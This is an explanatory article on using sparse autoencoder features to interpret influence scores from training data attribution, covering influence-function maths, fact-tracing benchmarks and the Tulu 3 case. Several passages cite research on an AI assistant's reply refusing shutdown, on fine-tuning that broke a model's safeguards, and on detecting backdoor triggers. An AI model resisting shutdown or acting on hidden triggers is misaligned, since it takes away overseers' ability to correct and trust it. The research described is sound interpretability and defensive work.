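# Using sparse autoencoder features to interpret influential training examples

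## Influence scores, sparse autoencoder features and how they are combined

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. If a language model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, its developer can use an attribution method to give every training text an influence score, then read the texts with the most extreme scores. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from separate research into how models work internally. An SAE is a small network that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, each with a short text label such as "mentions of dogs". Since late 2025, several groups have combined the two methods, mostly on small models, hoping the labels will help explain the scores.

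The scores need explaining because a ranked list leaves most of the work to whoever reads it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to let its users shut it down, and searched for the pretraining texts that did most to make that reply likely. For a model with 52 billion parameters the top texts included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, and a quarrel between the body parts of someone with chronic illness. The researchers saw a common theme, the wish to go on living. That is plausible. But all three are also dramatic passages full of speech or inner monologue, and a reader cannot tell from the ranking which of the two mattered. (For a model of 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words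 like "continue" and "existing" with the reply and had little else to do with it.)

Grosse and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to summarise the top texts for seven such queries. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, distrust this kind of reading because people notice different things, miss patterns and tend to find what they expected. There is also evidence that high scores often correlate with shared wording, which makes it even riskier to explain those scores confidently by meaning.

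### From one training example to a score

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. This is impractical to do for every example in a large dataset. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied a faster technique from robust statistics. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's output would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight.

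L(z, θ) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on example z. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives the text a low probability. The derivation has five steps.

1. Training finds the parameters θ₀ that minimise the average loss over n examples, J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).
2. Give one example z a little extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and its minimum lies at slightly different parameters, θ(ε).
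3. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
4. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is H · dθ/dε + g_train = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, and g_train is the gradient of the loss on z. Hence dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_train.
5. Let g_test be the gradient of the loss on a test text. By the chain rule, the test loss changes at the rate g_testᵀ · dθ/dε, which gives the influence score:

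I = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

A negative score means that giving the training example more weight lowers the test loss, so the example helped. Removing an example is equivalent to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I/n.

Other papers use different sign conventions, so anyone comparing scores has to check which one applies. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips the sign, so a positive score marks an example that supports the prediction. Grosse and colleagues keep the minus sign but measure the log-probability of the reply instead of the loss, which Koh and Liang use, so they also look for positive scores.

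A model with two parameters can show how the Hessian affects influence scores. Let H = diag(4, 1), which means that the training loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. Let g_test = (2, 1), and let two training examples have gradients g_A = (2, 0) and g_B = (0, 1). The dot product with g_test is 4 for A and 1 for B, so A looks four times as important when the Hessian is ignored. With the Hessian included, H⁻¹ g_test = (0.5, 1). The dot product of this vector with either training gradient is 1, so both influence scores are −1. In a training set of 1,000 examples, removing either A or B would raise the test loss by about 0.001.

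Example A has the larger gradient, but it pushes on a parameter that is hard to move because changing it would greatly increase the loss on the rest of the training data. Example B pushes in a direction where the loss is flat, so it can move the parameters more easily.

The Hessian correction can change whether an example is scored as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on one test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, but when they included it, many of the 7s were scored as harmful.

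All of this assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks have no such single point, and developers usually stop training before the loss settles. The estimates can still be accurate. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted changes in loss and the changes they measured by removing examples and training further. For large language models, Grosse and colleagues interpret the score more cautiously, as an estimate of what would happen if one nudged the finished model to fit the example while keeping its outputs and parameters close to where they are. They expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of new circuits. The score is therefore a local estimate, and only a retraining test (remove or add the examples a method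 picks, train again, measure the behaviour) can show whether it holds for a real training run.

### Why the Hessian needs an approximation

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. Iterative methods avoid constructing the matrix, but they may need thousands of steps for each query, and each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient.

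Grosse and colleagues used eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which replaces the Hessian with a much smaller approximation. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, a relative of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their current values. This matrix never has negative curvature, and adding a small constant (the damping term) to its diagonal guarantees that an inverse exists. EK-FAC then ignores all interaction between layers, so each layer has its own block.

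One block is still too big, because a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights and its block has a row for each. At any one token, the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of two short vectors, the activations coming into the layer and the gradient at its output. K-FAC, a method that takes less computation than EK-FAC, assumes that these vectors vary independently, which lets it approximate the block with two matrices of 4,096 rows each. The vectors don't vary independently, so K-FAC misjudges how much the loss curves in each direction. EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues by keeping K-FAC's directions, remeasuring how much the gradients vary along each one, and using those measurements as the curvature.

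Computing H⁻¹ g_test first, once for each test text, saves work because each training example then requires only one gradient and one dot product. Even so, computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did, so Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of their corpus.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that the eigenvalue correction improves influence estimates in practice, though EK-FAC inherits from K-FAC the assumption that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy each simplification loses. They trained small networks on digit images about 5,000 times per setting, leaving out different parts of the data, and checked how well each version of the score predicted the results. The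 exact Hessian generally did best, followed by EK-FAC and then K-FAC. Across networks trained for different lengths of time, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 41 to 60 per cent of the total approximation error. Hong and colleagues warn that the ordering found in these tiny networks may not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

### From activations to labelled features

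An influence score is a single number for a whole text. SAEs provide the finer detail needed to describe what is in the text.

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, the activation x. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. An SAE rewrites x as a much longer list, a, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

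a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. Older SAEs use ReLU, which zeroes negative values, and are trained with a penalty on activity. Many newer ones use TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. The list a is the sparse code, and each position in it is one feature. The second line is the decoder, whose output x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the model's activations. If only features 42 and 907 are active on a token, with strengths 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is three times the direction of feature 42, plus half the direction of feature 907, plus the constant b_dec.

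The SAE is trained to make x̂ close to x while keeping only a few features active. The limit on active features stops the SAE from simply copying x into the longer list, where the entries would mean no more than the original numbers. As a result, the tokens that activate a given feature tend to have something in common that a person can recognise. The reconstruction x̂ never matches x exactly, and no feature covers the difference.

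Training a sparse autoencoder produces features that are numbered but not labeled. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to label them. A language model receives ten random phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and writes a short description of what is present in the first ten. The inactive phrases provide contrast. For example, if all twenty phrases are polite chat messages, "polite chat message" is a poor label because it doesn't distinguish the two groups. The feature then keeps the same label for any text.

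A label is therefore a guess based on twenty phrases, and a separate test is needed to tell whether it describes a meaning or only a particular wording. Jiang and colleagues do not fully trust the labels either, and had the 200 most relevant ones rewritten before comparing the outputs of different models.

The method labels a whole document by running it through a reader model, here Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE of 65,536 features, and recording the highest value each feature reaches on any token. A single token can give a document a label, so long documents get many labels. The reader model can differ from both the model that wrote the text and any model later trained on it.

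### Four ways to combine them

The simplest use of features involves no influence score. Researchers label the training texts with features and look for those that are unusually common or that occur together. Jiang and colleagues did this with 5,000 internet comments and found that features for offensive language occurred alongside features for race, gender and religion. These results describe the comments and don't depend on training a model on them, but they can suggest what a model might learn.

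One can also rank the examples by influence first, then use features to summarise the top and bottom of the list and see what the influential examples have in common. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, did this for reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at a problem. They scored each attempt by the plain product of its gradient with the gradient from a set of good solutions, without a Hessian, and discarded attempts with negative scores. Then they trained an SAE on vectors that represented the attempts and looked at the five features most often active in each group. Attempts with positive scores activated features for explicit step-by-step arithmetic and clear algebra, while those with negative scores activated features for shortcuts, inconsistent logic and repetitive errors. Training on the filtered attempts worked better than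 training after discarding half at random, which is decent evidence for the scores but not for the feature labels, since the filter didn't use them.

A third option changes the target of the score. The derivation above works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters, so g_test can be the gradient of a feature's activation on a test text instead of the gradient of the loss. Kowal and colleagues call this Concept Influence. The target can also be another concept vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait such as "evil". The score then estimates how much a training example would strengthen the model's representation of that trait. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the target to a set of symbolic rules, fitted to the model's behaviour, that take SAE features as inputs.

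All of these give each example at most one score. Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, divide that score among the example's SAE features. They insert an SAE into the middle of the model, so that the later layers work from its reconstruction, and calculate how much each active feature of a training example contributes to that example's influence on a test answer. Inactive features get a share of zero.

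A feature can be active on influential training examples without being the reason they changed the model. For example, if every piece of bad medical advice in a training set happens to open with a cheerful greeting, a feature for cheerful greetings will be active on all the most influential examples, and a summary will list it next to the features for drugs and doses. Yet a model retrained without the greetings may be just as dangerous. A feature can also rank highly just because it is common. If it is active on nine tenths of the whole dataset, it will probably be active on about nine tenths of the influential examples too.

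Labelling and summarising can show only that the texts, or those with high scores, contain X. The features may also come from a different model than the one being trained. Kowal and colleagues used features from Google's Gemma to summarise the data that influenced Qwen2.5-7B, and a distinct feature in Gemma may play no part in how Qwen learns. Concept Influence does concern the model being trained, but a high score is only an estimate that training on the example strengthens X inside that model. The cause could be anything in the text, including something that does not look like X.

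Splitting the influence score among features comes closest to showing that X in the text caused its influence on the model. But the calculation relies on an approximate Hessian, an imperfect reconstruction, and the assumption that the effect of a small change in a feature approximates the effect of switching it off. Confirming the claim requires removing X from the texts, leaving everything else unchanged, and retraining the model.

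## Tracing facts: when word matching rivals gradient scores

Describing the top-ranked training examples with features explains little if the attribution method ranked the wrong examples highly. Facts offer a convenient check, because a person can usually tell which training texts state a given fact. Researchers have run this check since 2022, and simple word matching has repeatedly beaten gradient-based scores on real facts. The implications are less clear, because a text can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it.

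### The first fact-tracing benchmark

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) took Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they express, blanked out the subject or object of each fact, and fine-tuned the language model mT5-base to fill in the blanks. They then queried the model about the same facts with short template sentences, and tested how well each attribution method found the training sentences that expressed those facts. The main test used only facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, which it had probably learned from the fine-tuning data.

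The word-matching baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that never consults the model. It treats the query and the training text as bags of words and adds up a score for each word w they share:

score = Σ idf(w) · f(w)(k + 1) / (f(w) + k(1 − b + bℓ))

Here idf(w) is large for rare words and small for common ones, f(w) is the number of times w occurs in the training text, and ℓ is the length of that text divided by the average length. The constants k and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, in a text of average length, a word contributes its idf if it occurs once and only 1.96 times its idf if it occurs ten times. So a sentence that mentions "Obama" and "Hawaii" once each will outrank one that repeats "was" and "in" many times.

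The gradient method was TracIn, which leaves out the Hessian. It compares the gradients of the training example and the query at several points during training and adds up the similarities. A third method compared the model's internal activations on the two texts. The measure was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. Scores here are multiplied by 100, so a method that always ranked its first correct sentence second would score 50.

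| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 87.69 |
| TracIn (best version) | 62.38 | 100.00 |
| Activation similarity (best version) | 64.29 | 99.58 |

The comparison on real facts gave an advantage to the two methods that use the model. Running them on every sentence would have taken too much compute, so they ranked only a short list for each query: all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 with the same answer and 100 chosen at random. Their scores are therefore upper limits, while BM25's is exact.

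Akyürek and colleagues suspected two causes. The first was saturation: once a model already predicts a fact, the gradient is close to zero and little is left to trace. This was a concern because mT5 had already been trained on all of Wikipedia. The second was that the real queries shared much of their wording with the source sentences, which favors BM25. To remove both problems, they invented facts about entities with four spellings each (such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity") and paraphrased the relations between them. The gradient method then outperformed BM25, though still on short lists of candidates.

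### Stating a fact and changing a prediction

A benchmark like this counts a training sentence as correct if it states the fact, whereas an influence score estimates how much the sentence changes the prediction. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and built a gradient method, TrackStar, that was efficient enough to score every passage.

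For 5,415 facts, they checked whether each method's top results stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a top result and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The next table gives the average rise over the top ten results when the methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. MRR here runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of the sentences | MRR | Rise in probability |
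|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | 0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52% |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that sentences stating the fact moved the prediction less than the sentences TrackStar picked, many of which do not state it. When the methods searched all of C4, BM25 was still far better at finding the facts (0.687 against 0.338), but TrackStar's picks still had more effect on the prediction (2.11% against 0.83%).

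The passages TrackStar ranks as most influential often don't state the fact in question. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was the biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues think the model may be guessing from associations between names and nationalities. Of TrackStar's top passages, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name, which could make the model more likely to produce that name. But for facts that appeared in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top results did state the fact.

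The extra training step measures how one more exposure to an example changes a finished model, which is different from a retraining test. Gradient scores estimate something close to that change, so the test somewhat favored TrackStar. The result also depends on saturation, since another exposure to a fact the model has already learned may have little effect, even if the same sentence had a large effect the first time.

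### Wording and theme as models grow

As Chang and colleagues moved to larger models and longer training, TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar shift from shared wording to shared subject matter. One of their queries was a school maths problem about a girl selling clips. For the model with 810 million parameters, an influential text was a legal document about the clips that secure a lift. For the model with 52 billion, it was a worked explanation of averages. Another query asked for a plan to make paperclips, and one of the smaller model's influential texts was just the word "paper" over and over. (Simple factual queries were an exception. Even the small model's top texts often contained the information it needed.)

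A translation test gives the best evidence that the large model's scores reflect more than wording. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English texts that most influenced a reply refusing shutdown, translated the query and reply into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same English texts again. The translations share almost no words with those texts. The scores dropped to almost nothing for the smallest model, but more of the influence remained as model size increased.

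They also wrote test sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sentence left its influence score high as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Changing the meaning lowered the score. Putting the name first also lowered it a lot, even though the meaning stayed the same. Deleting everything about the presidency from the name-first version made no further difference, so its remaining influence came from the name alone.

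Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model processes preceding words from its lower layers upwards but forms its detailed predictions in the upper layers. Training on a name in one role therefore need not change how the model handles it in the other. They also warn that real training might transfer the fact between roles in ways that a local estimate misses.

### Do the scores work at all?

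Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful requests and answers mixed with about 230 harmless ones. When they traced the model's harmful answers, the gradient methods ranked a harmful training example as most influential at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for activation similarity. On a task with five emotions, the gradient methods matched a test sentence to a training example of the same emotion in 27 to 33% of cases, compared with 88.5% for activation similarity. On arithmetic problems, though, every method scored 98% or more.

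They give three reasons. The first is that they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They argue that the Hessian then contains so little information that the damping constant outweighs it and the correction does almost nothing. This fits their results, where methods with and without a Hessian often performed alike. The second is that gradients become unreliable as fine-tuning goes on. The third is that parameter changes do not track behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far (0.13), yet only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests.

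The third reason is weaker than it looks, because an influence score depends on the direction the parameters move as well as the distance. The harmless and harmful models ended up 0.18 apart, further from each other than either was from the starting point, so they had moved in different directions.

Another problem is that the main test assumes the harmful examples were the influential ones. That is reasonable for the harmful set as a whole, since fine-tuning on it did break the model's safeguards, but less obviously so for the emotion labels. Activation similarity may also have succeeded partly by matching format. In the paper's illustration, the query and the retrieved training example both begin "Give step-by-step instructions", and both answers are numbered lists.

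Li and colleagues ran one retraining check, which supports their findings. Models fine-tuned on examples chosen by activation similarity did better on the emotion and grammar tasks than those fine-tuned on examples chosen by influence. But they did not test EK-FAC, so their results are the strongest evidence against less compute-intensive approximations used with LoRA.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take nearly the opposite view. They hold that influence between two inputs reflects a shared internal mechanism, "not merely surface-level similarity". They use it to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Their method shifts the model's parameters slightly many times and records the loss on a suspect input and on a set of trusted ones. If the losses rise and fall together, the inputs probably rely on the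 same mechanism. On language models, this separated triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect), even when an attacker had disguised the activations.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) reports a related experiment on a small model trained on addition and division modulo 97. A similar measurement split the problems into two clear clusters, one for each operation. Both results suggest that influence can reflect mechanisms, but wording could also explain them, since a trigger can itself be a phrase and the arithmetic model must get some cue about which operation to perform.

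### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, simpler baselines remained competitive, and the results depended on how each task was set up. *Under the Influence* (2026) measured the share of the ten highest-ranked training texts that had the property the query was about. This share reached 86% for one grammatical construction (sentences such as "there are many"), but for facts it was at most 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

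Part of the trouble may be how methods combine token scores into document scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned models on fictitious knowledge, so the correct sources were known. Only a few tokens in each document carried useful evidence, and averaging in the rest diluted it. Counting only the highest token scores raised the share of correct sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points, although redundant documents and distractors still made every source harder to find.

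The choice of attribution method also changes which texts researchers explain. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found little agreement between scores based on gradients, internal activations and surface similarity. A summary of the top examples may therefore reflect the attribution method as much as the model.

Better Hessian approximations are one way to improve. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid parameter gradients altogether:

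1. They divide the training examples among many overlapping random subsets, up to 1,000 in their largest experiment.
2. For each subset, they learn a small correction to the model's outputs, computed from its activations. The correction improves predictions on that subset and leaves predictions on other texts mostly alone.
3. They apply every correction to a test text and record how much each one changes the loss.
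4. They look for a set of influence scores, one per training example, that adds up to the recorded changes. If only the corrections for subsets 2, 5 and 9 help, an example that belongs to exactly those three is a likely source.

With 1,000 measurements and about 11.4 million examples, countless sets of scores would fit, so STRIDE looks for one in which most examples score zero. On pretrained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, it got the best linear datamodelling score, which measures how well a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on different subsets. It also ran more than 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives. Its main risk is assuming that only a few examples matter for any prediction, since Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over a great many texts. The corrections also only approximate training on a subset, because Dagli and colleagues learn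 them without retraining the model.

### Does word overlap show that the scores are biased?

High-scoring examples often share words with the query, especially in small models. This may be because the model itself relies on those words, rather than because influence scores favour word overlap. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' internal representations can tell a paraphrase from a sentence that reuses the same words with a different meaning. Both pretrained and instruction-tuned models made errors that suggest they rely on shared words. For such a model, an attribution method that returned texts with matching words could be accurate.

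*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* examined a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, a pattern known to mislead such classifiers. The most influential training pairs had the same kind of overlap between their two sentences, even though their subjects were unrelated to the test pair's. One of the top examples was "Because you're having fun", paired with itself. So the scores reflected word overlap within each training pair rather than words shared with the test pair.

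Retraining supported these scores. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of the training data cut the classifier's confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing a random tenth barely changed it. Even so, the paper treats a pattern among influential examples as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model exploits it.

Some of the overlap comes from the method. When Chang and colleagues first computed their scores, many top results just matched the query template, with phrases like "is located in the following country". They then reduced the weight of roughly 1,000 gradient directions that the queries had in common. The new top results stated the fact more often and had slightly more effect on the model (a rise of 0.90% instead of 0.87%). The effect should have shrunk if the template matches had been driving the predictions, so at least some of those matches were noise.

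Researchers can also create word overlap before they compute any scores, because some save compute by searching only texts that already share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues did this for some searches and warn that it can introduce a significant bias.

A fairer test would retrain the model without the influential texts, retrain it separately without texts chosen for their wording alone, and compare the results. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses this design to study how models learn grammar. It compares the 60,000 most influential sentences that do not contain the construction being studied with 60,000 selected by BM25 and with random sentences of similar length and word frequency. If removing the influential sentences harms the model's grammar more than removing BM25's selections, the influence scores capture something that word matching misses.

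## Labelling training data without influence scores: Tulu 3 and human preference data

Because influence scores are unreliable, researchers may prefer to work without them. They can use feature labels alone to find patterns in the training texts, then check whether the trained model has picked them up. They can search for patterns even before anyone has trained a model on the data. But a pattern in the data may have had no effect on the model, so the conclusions depend heavily on how researchers follow up on it.

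Jiang and colleagues used this approach to explain a verbal habit of Tulu 3, an open model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the finished model without retraining it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied a different kind of SAE to human preference data, and their tests did include retraining.

### Turning a text into yes/no labels

Jiang and colleagues took their features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and kept each feature's highest value in a text. If aᵢ(t) is the strength of feature i on token t, that value is:

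vᵢ = maxₜ aᵢ(t)

They call the full list of values an SAE embedding. For most of their searches, they kept only whether each feature was active anywhere in the text.

Taking the maximum keeps small details that an average would hide. Suppose a 300-token recipe ends with one emoji, and the emoji feature has a strength of 2.1 on that token and zero everywhere else. The average is 0.007, but the maximum is 2.1. The drawback is that the recipe gets the same "yes" label as a message made entirely of emojis.

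The search can only return properties for which the SAE has a labelled feature. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and they suspect the rest are missing because Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, removed many features for harmful content. If so, the search may miss some harmful training data.

To compare two datasets, they subtract one frequency from the other:

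dᵢ = fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B)

Here fᵢ(A) is the share of texts in dataset A with a yes for feature i. With more than two datasets, they subtract the highest frequency among the others, so a feature counts as distinctive of A only if it is more common there than in any other dataset.

To find features that occur together, they use normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It compares how often two features share a text with how often they would do so by chance:

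NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

P(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both i and j. NPMI is 0 when the features are independent and 1 when neither ever occurs without the other.

Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, 20 are in Croatian, 50 contain emojis and 10 have both properties. If these were independent, we would expect one text to have both (0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000), so the actual overlap is ten times the expected one. The numerator is log 10 ≈ 2.30, the denominator is −log 0.01 ≈ 4.61, and the NPMI is 0.5.

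Jiang and colleagues mostly looked at pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 or 0.8, which are strict cutoffs. Even if all 20 Croatian texts contained emojis, the NPMI would be only 0.77, because 30 texts in other languages also contain them. A one-way rule like "every Croatian text has emojis" can therefore fall below the 0.8 cutoff.

There are about two billion pairs of features, and many of those with a high NPMI are obvious, like dogs and pets. So the researchers kept only pairs whose labels have little in common, as measured by a text-embedding model. They also had a language model discard labels that describe only generic grammar or formatting. This second filter shortens the list, but it may also remove some patterns that matter, because models learn grammar and formatting too.

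### Compared with asking a language model

An alternative is to give the texts to a language model and ask what stands out. Jiang and colleagues tested this by planting ten generated texts among 990 from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The planted texts were Croatian passages full of emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic arguments in academic prose.

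The SAE method recovered all of these pairings. A language model given the same 1,000 texts and asked for up to ten correlations found the pairings in some runs and missed them in others, although only the order of the texts changed between runs.

In a larger test, the language model processed 10,000 texts in ten batches. When 1% of the texts were planted, it detected the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one.

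The comparison somewhat favors the SAE method. The researchers counted a pair of features as a success if its labels contained keywords they had chosen in advance, such as "Slavic" and "emoji". Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to spot that pair in a long list of candidates. The researchers also usually used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model because of its low cost. A stronger model might miss less.

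The SAE method also uses a language model, but gives it much less text. To compare datasets, the model only relabels the 200 features with the largest frequency differences and turns them into at most ten hypotheses. The methods that use only a language model compare the responses prompt by prompt, then either summarise or cluster the differences. The next table shows how many tokens each method used to generate its hypotheses.

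| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against a panel of others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model against its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without an added instruction | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The reduction in tokens is largest in the first row because the researchers can label each model's responses once and reuse the labels in every comparison. The figures are token counts, so they don't show how much money is saved. In the last row, Llama 70B processed 6.3 million of the SAE method's 7.4 million tokens, so the saving in money depends on what it costs to run that model.

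The SAE's hypotheses also matched the responses better, according to a language-model judge, when many models were compared. With only two sets of responses, the methods did about equally well. Asking a language model directly is better for finding a plain difference in subject. GPT-5 scored 0.90 out of 1 at identifying the film genre that set one group of plot descriptions apart, while the SAE features scored 0.75.

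Many of the differences the features revealed were in form. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B differed most from the other models in its use of tables, which were 38 percentage points more common than in the closest other model. Its next largest difference was its use of garbled special characters (35 points). Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out for opening with phrases like "Of course!" (51 points).

The same thing happened with correlations in the Pile. Features for questions and answers occurred together with features for software, and features for biography with features for category lists. Both pairs reflect the layout of the source websites, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia.

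### Texts that have a property and texts about it

Sensitivity to form helps someone search training data for a behaviour. A developer who wants to know where a model learned to flatter its users needs to find responses that flatter, but search based on ordinary text embeddings tends to return essays about flattery instead.

For example, Jiang and colleagues searched a set of chatbot responses for ones stuck in a loop. An embedding search returned a response explaining that "the context memory is getting corrupted". The SAE search returned a French sentence that kept repeating "de la peur et" ("of fear and").

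They ran 30 to 50 searches of this kind on each of six collections and scored the results by average precision, which is 1 if every matching text ranks above every non-matching one. They compared the SAE search with an embedding search that used example phrases written by a language model. The SAE search scored higher on chatbot responses (0.418 to 0.373), reasoning traces (0.409 to 0.333) and short stories (0.468 to 0.406), but lower on users' prompts (0.361 to 0.412). The two practically tied on the Pile and on biology abstracts. Combining both rankings gave the best result on every collection except reasoning traces.

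The labels can still introduce confusion between having a property and mentioning it. In the search for brief responses, the best-matching feature was labelled "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses", which describes a request for brevity. The SAE scored 0.434 on that search and the embedding method scored 0.657. In the search for stories with a robot or an AI, the best match was a feature for AI as a technology, and the SAE scored less than half as high as the embedding method.

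### "I hope it is correct"

Tulu 3's fine-tuning data consists of prompts paired with the responses the model should learn to give. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of these pairs and computed the NPMI between features of the prompts and features of the responses. In one strange link, prompts with features for maths, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) tended to have responses with features for "hope".

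They read the examples and found that the responses to these maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model had produced 100 hypotheses about the same data but missed this pattern.

That was still only a fact about the data. To find out whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit, and what set it off, the researchers did the following:

1. They compared parts of the dataset with each other and drew up a list of five properties of prompts that might go with the phrase.
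2. They had a language model write new problems in which these properties varied. The problems covered maths and coding at school and undergraduate level. Some used LaTeX and some did not, some had several numbered parts and some only one, and some had a character in them, as in a typical word problem.
3. They gave the new problems to Tulu 3 and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model, and counted how often each used the phrase.

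The phrase "I hope it is correct" did appear in Tulu 3's responses, but never in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. Problems with several parts and a character triggered the phrase, even when they were undergraduate coding problems with no maths. Single-part problems without a character triggered it less often.

The dataset's creators had used another model to generate the responses, and the phrase came from the answer format in their instructions to that model. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had meant Tulu 3 to learn the phrase.

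Even without any retraining, this evidence makes it very likely that Tulu 3 got the phrase from its fine-tuning data, because the phrase is peculiar, it appears in the data after the same kinds of prompt, and a closely related model never uses it. The claim about triggers is also well supported, because the researchers changed the prompts and saw the responses change.

It is less clear which training examples caused the spread to coding. The maths examples may have taught Tulu 3 to use the phrase after any problem with several parts and a character, or some coding examples may have contained the phrase as well. Comparing the two models can't settle this, since they differ in all their training after pretraining. A test that would be easy to design is to delete the phrase from the maths responses, retrain on otherwise unchanged data, and see whether the phrase disappears from coding responses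 too.

The discovery is also fairly shallow. A list of the most repeated sentences in the responses would probably have turned up the phrase as well. The features added the link to particular kinds of prompt, which led to the experiment. But nearly everything in the explanation is format: a stock closing line, numbered parts, and the conventions of a word problem. The case is not evidence that feature labels can trace something like dishonesty or bad medical advice back to its source.

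### What annotators reward

After fine-tuning a model on example responses, developers often train it further on human preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The data records which response they chose but usually not why.

Movva and colleagues used an SAE to work out the reasons. They did not use a reader model's token activations. Their method has four steps:

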